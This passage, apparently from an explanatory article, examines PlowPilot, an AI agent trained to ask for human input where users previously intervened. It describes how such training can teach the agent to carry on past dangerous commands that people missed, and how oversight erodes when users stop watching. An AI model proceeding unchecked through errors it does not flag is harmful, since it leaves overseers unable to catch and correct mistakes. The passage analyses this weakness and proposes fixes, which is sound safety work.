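The trained model's questions were much better targeted, since half of them came at points where a person had intervened. But it asked nothing at 29 of the 37 interventions.

In a live test, 16 people rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier agent, which ran on the same underlying system. They felt it saved more time and rarely interrupted them unnecessarily. Only four had used both versions, and the researchers did not assign people to versions at random. The ratings also don't measure whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes.

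A model trained this way learns when people stepped in, which may not be when they should have. Every missed intervention enters the training data as a moment when the agent was right to carry on. If Anthropic had trained such a model on its 1,053 testers, 86% of the dangerous commands would have been examples of when not to ask. One group of PlowPilot's users never intervened in the recorded tasks, so the researchers left them out of the training data. A model trained on those users alone would never ask them anything, however badly the agent was doing.

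Occasional lapses matter less. If people catch a certain kind of error six times in ten and otherwise miss it through distraction, a model that asks whenever an intervention is more likely than not will ask every time, which would make it more reliable than the people it learned from. But it will not ask about an error that most people overlook.

The problem could also get worse with use. PlowPilot's users liked not having to watch continuously, but people who stop watching rarely intervene unless prompted. If developers retrained the model on those later sessions, they would have even fewer examples of errors it had failed to ask about. Salerno and colleagues give a similar warning about permission systems that learn from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

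Developers could instead label the training data by what happened afterwards. If a user later undid one of the agent's changes, the step that made the change would be labelled as one where the agent should have asked, even though the user had let it pass. Mistakes that nobody discovered would still be mislabelled, so developers would also need to replay some of the uneventful sessions and check the results.
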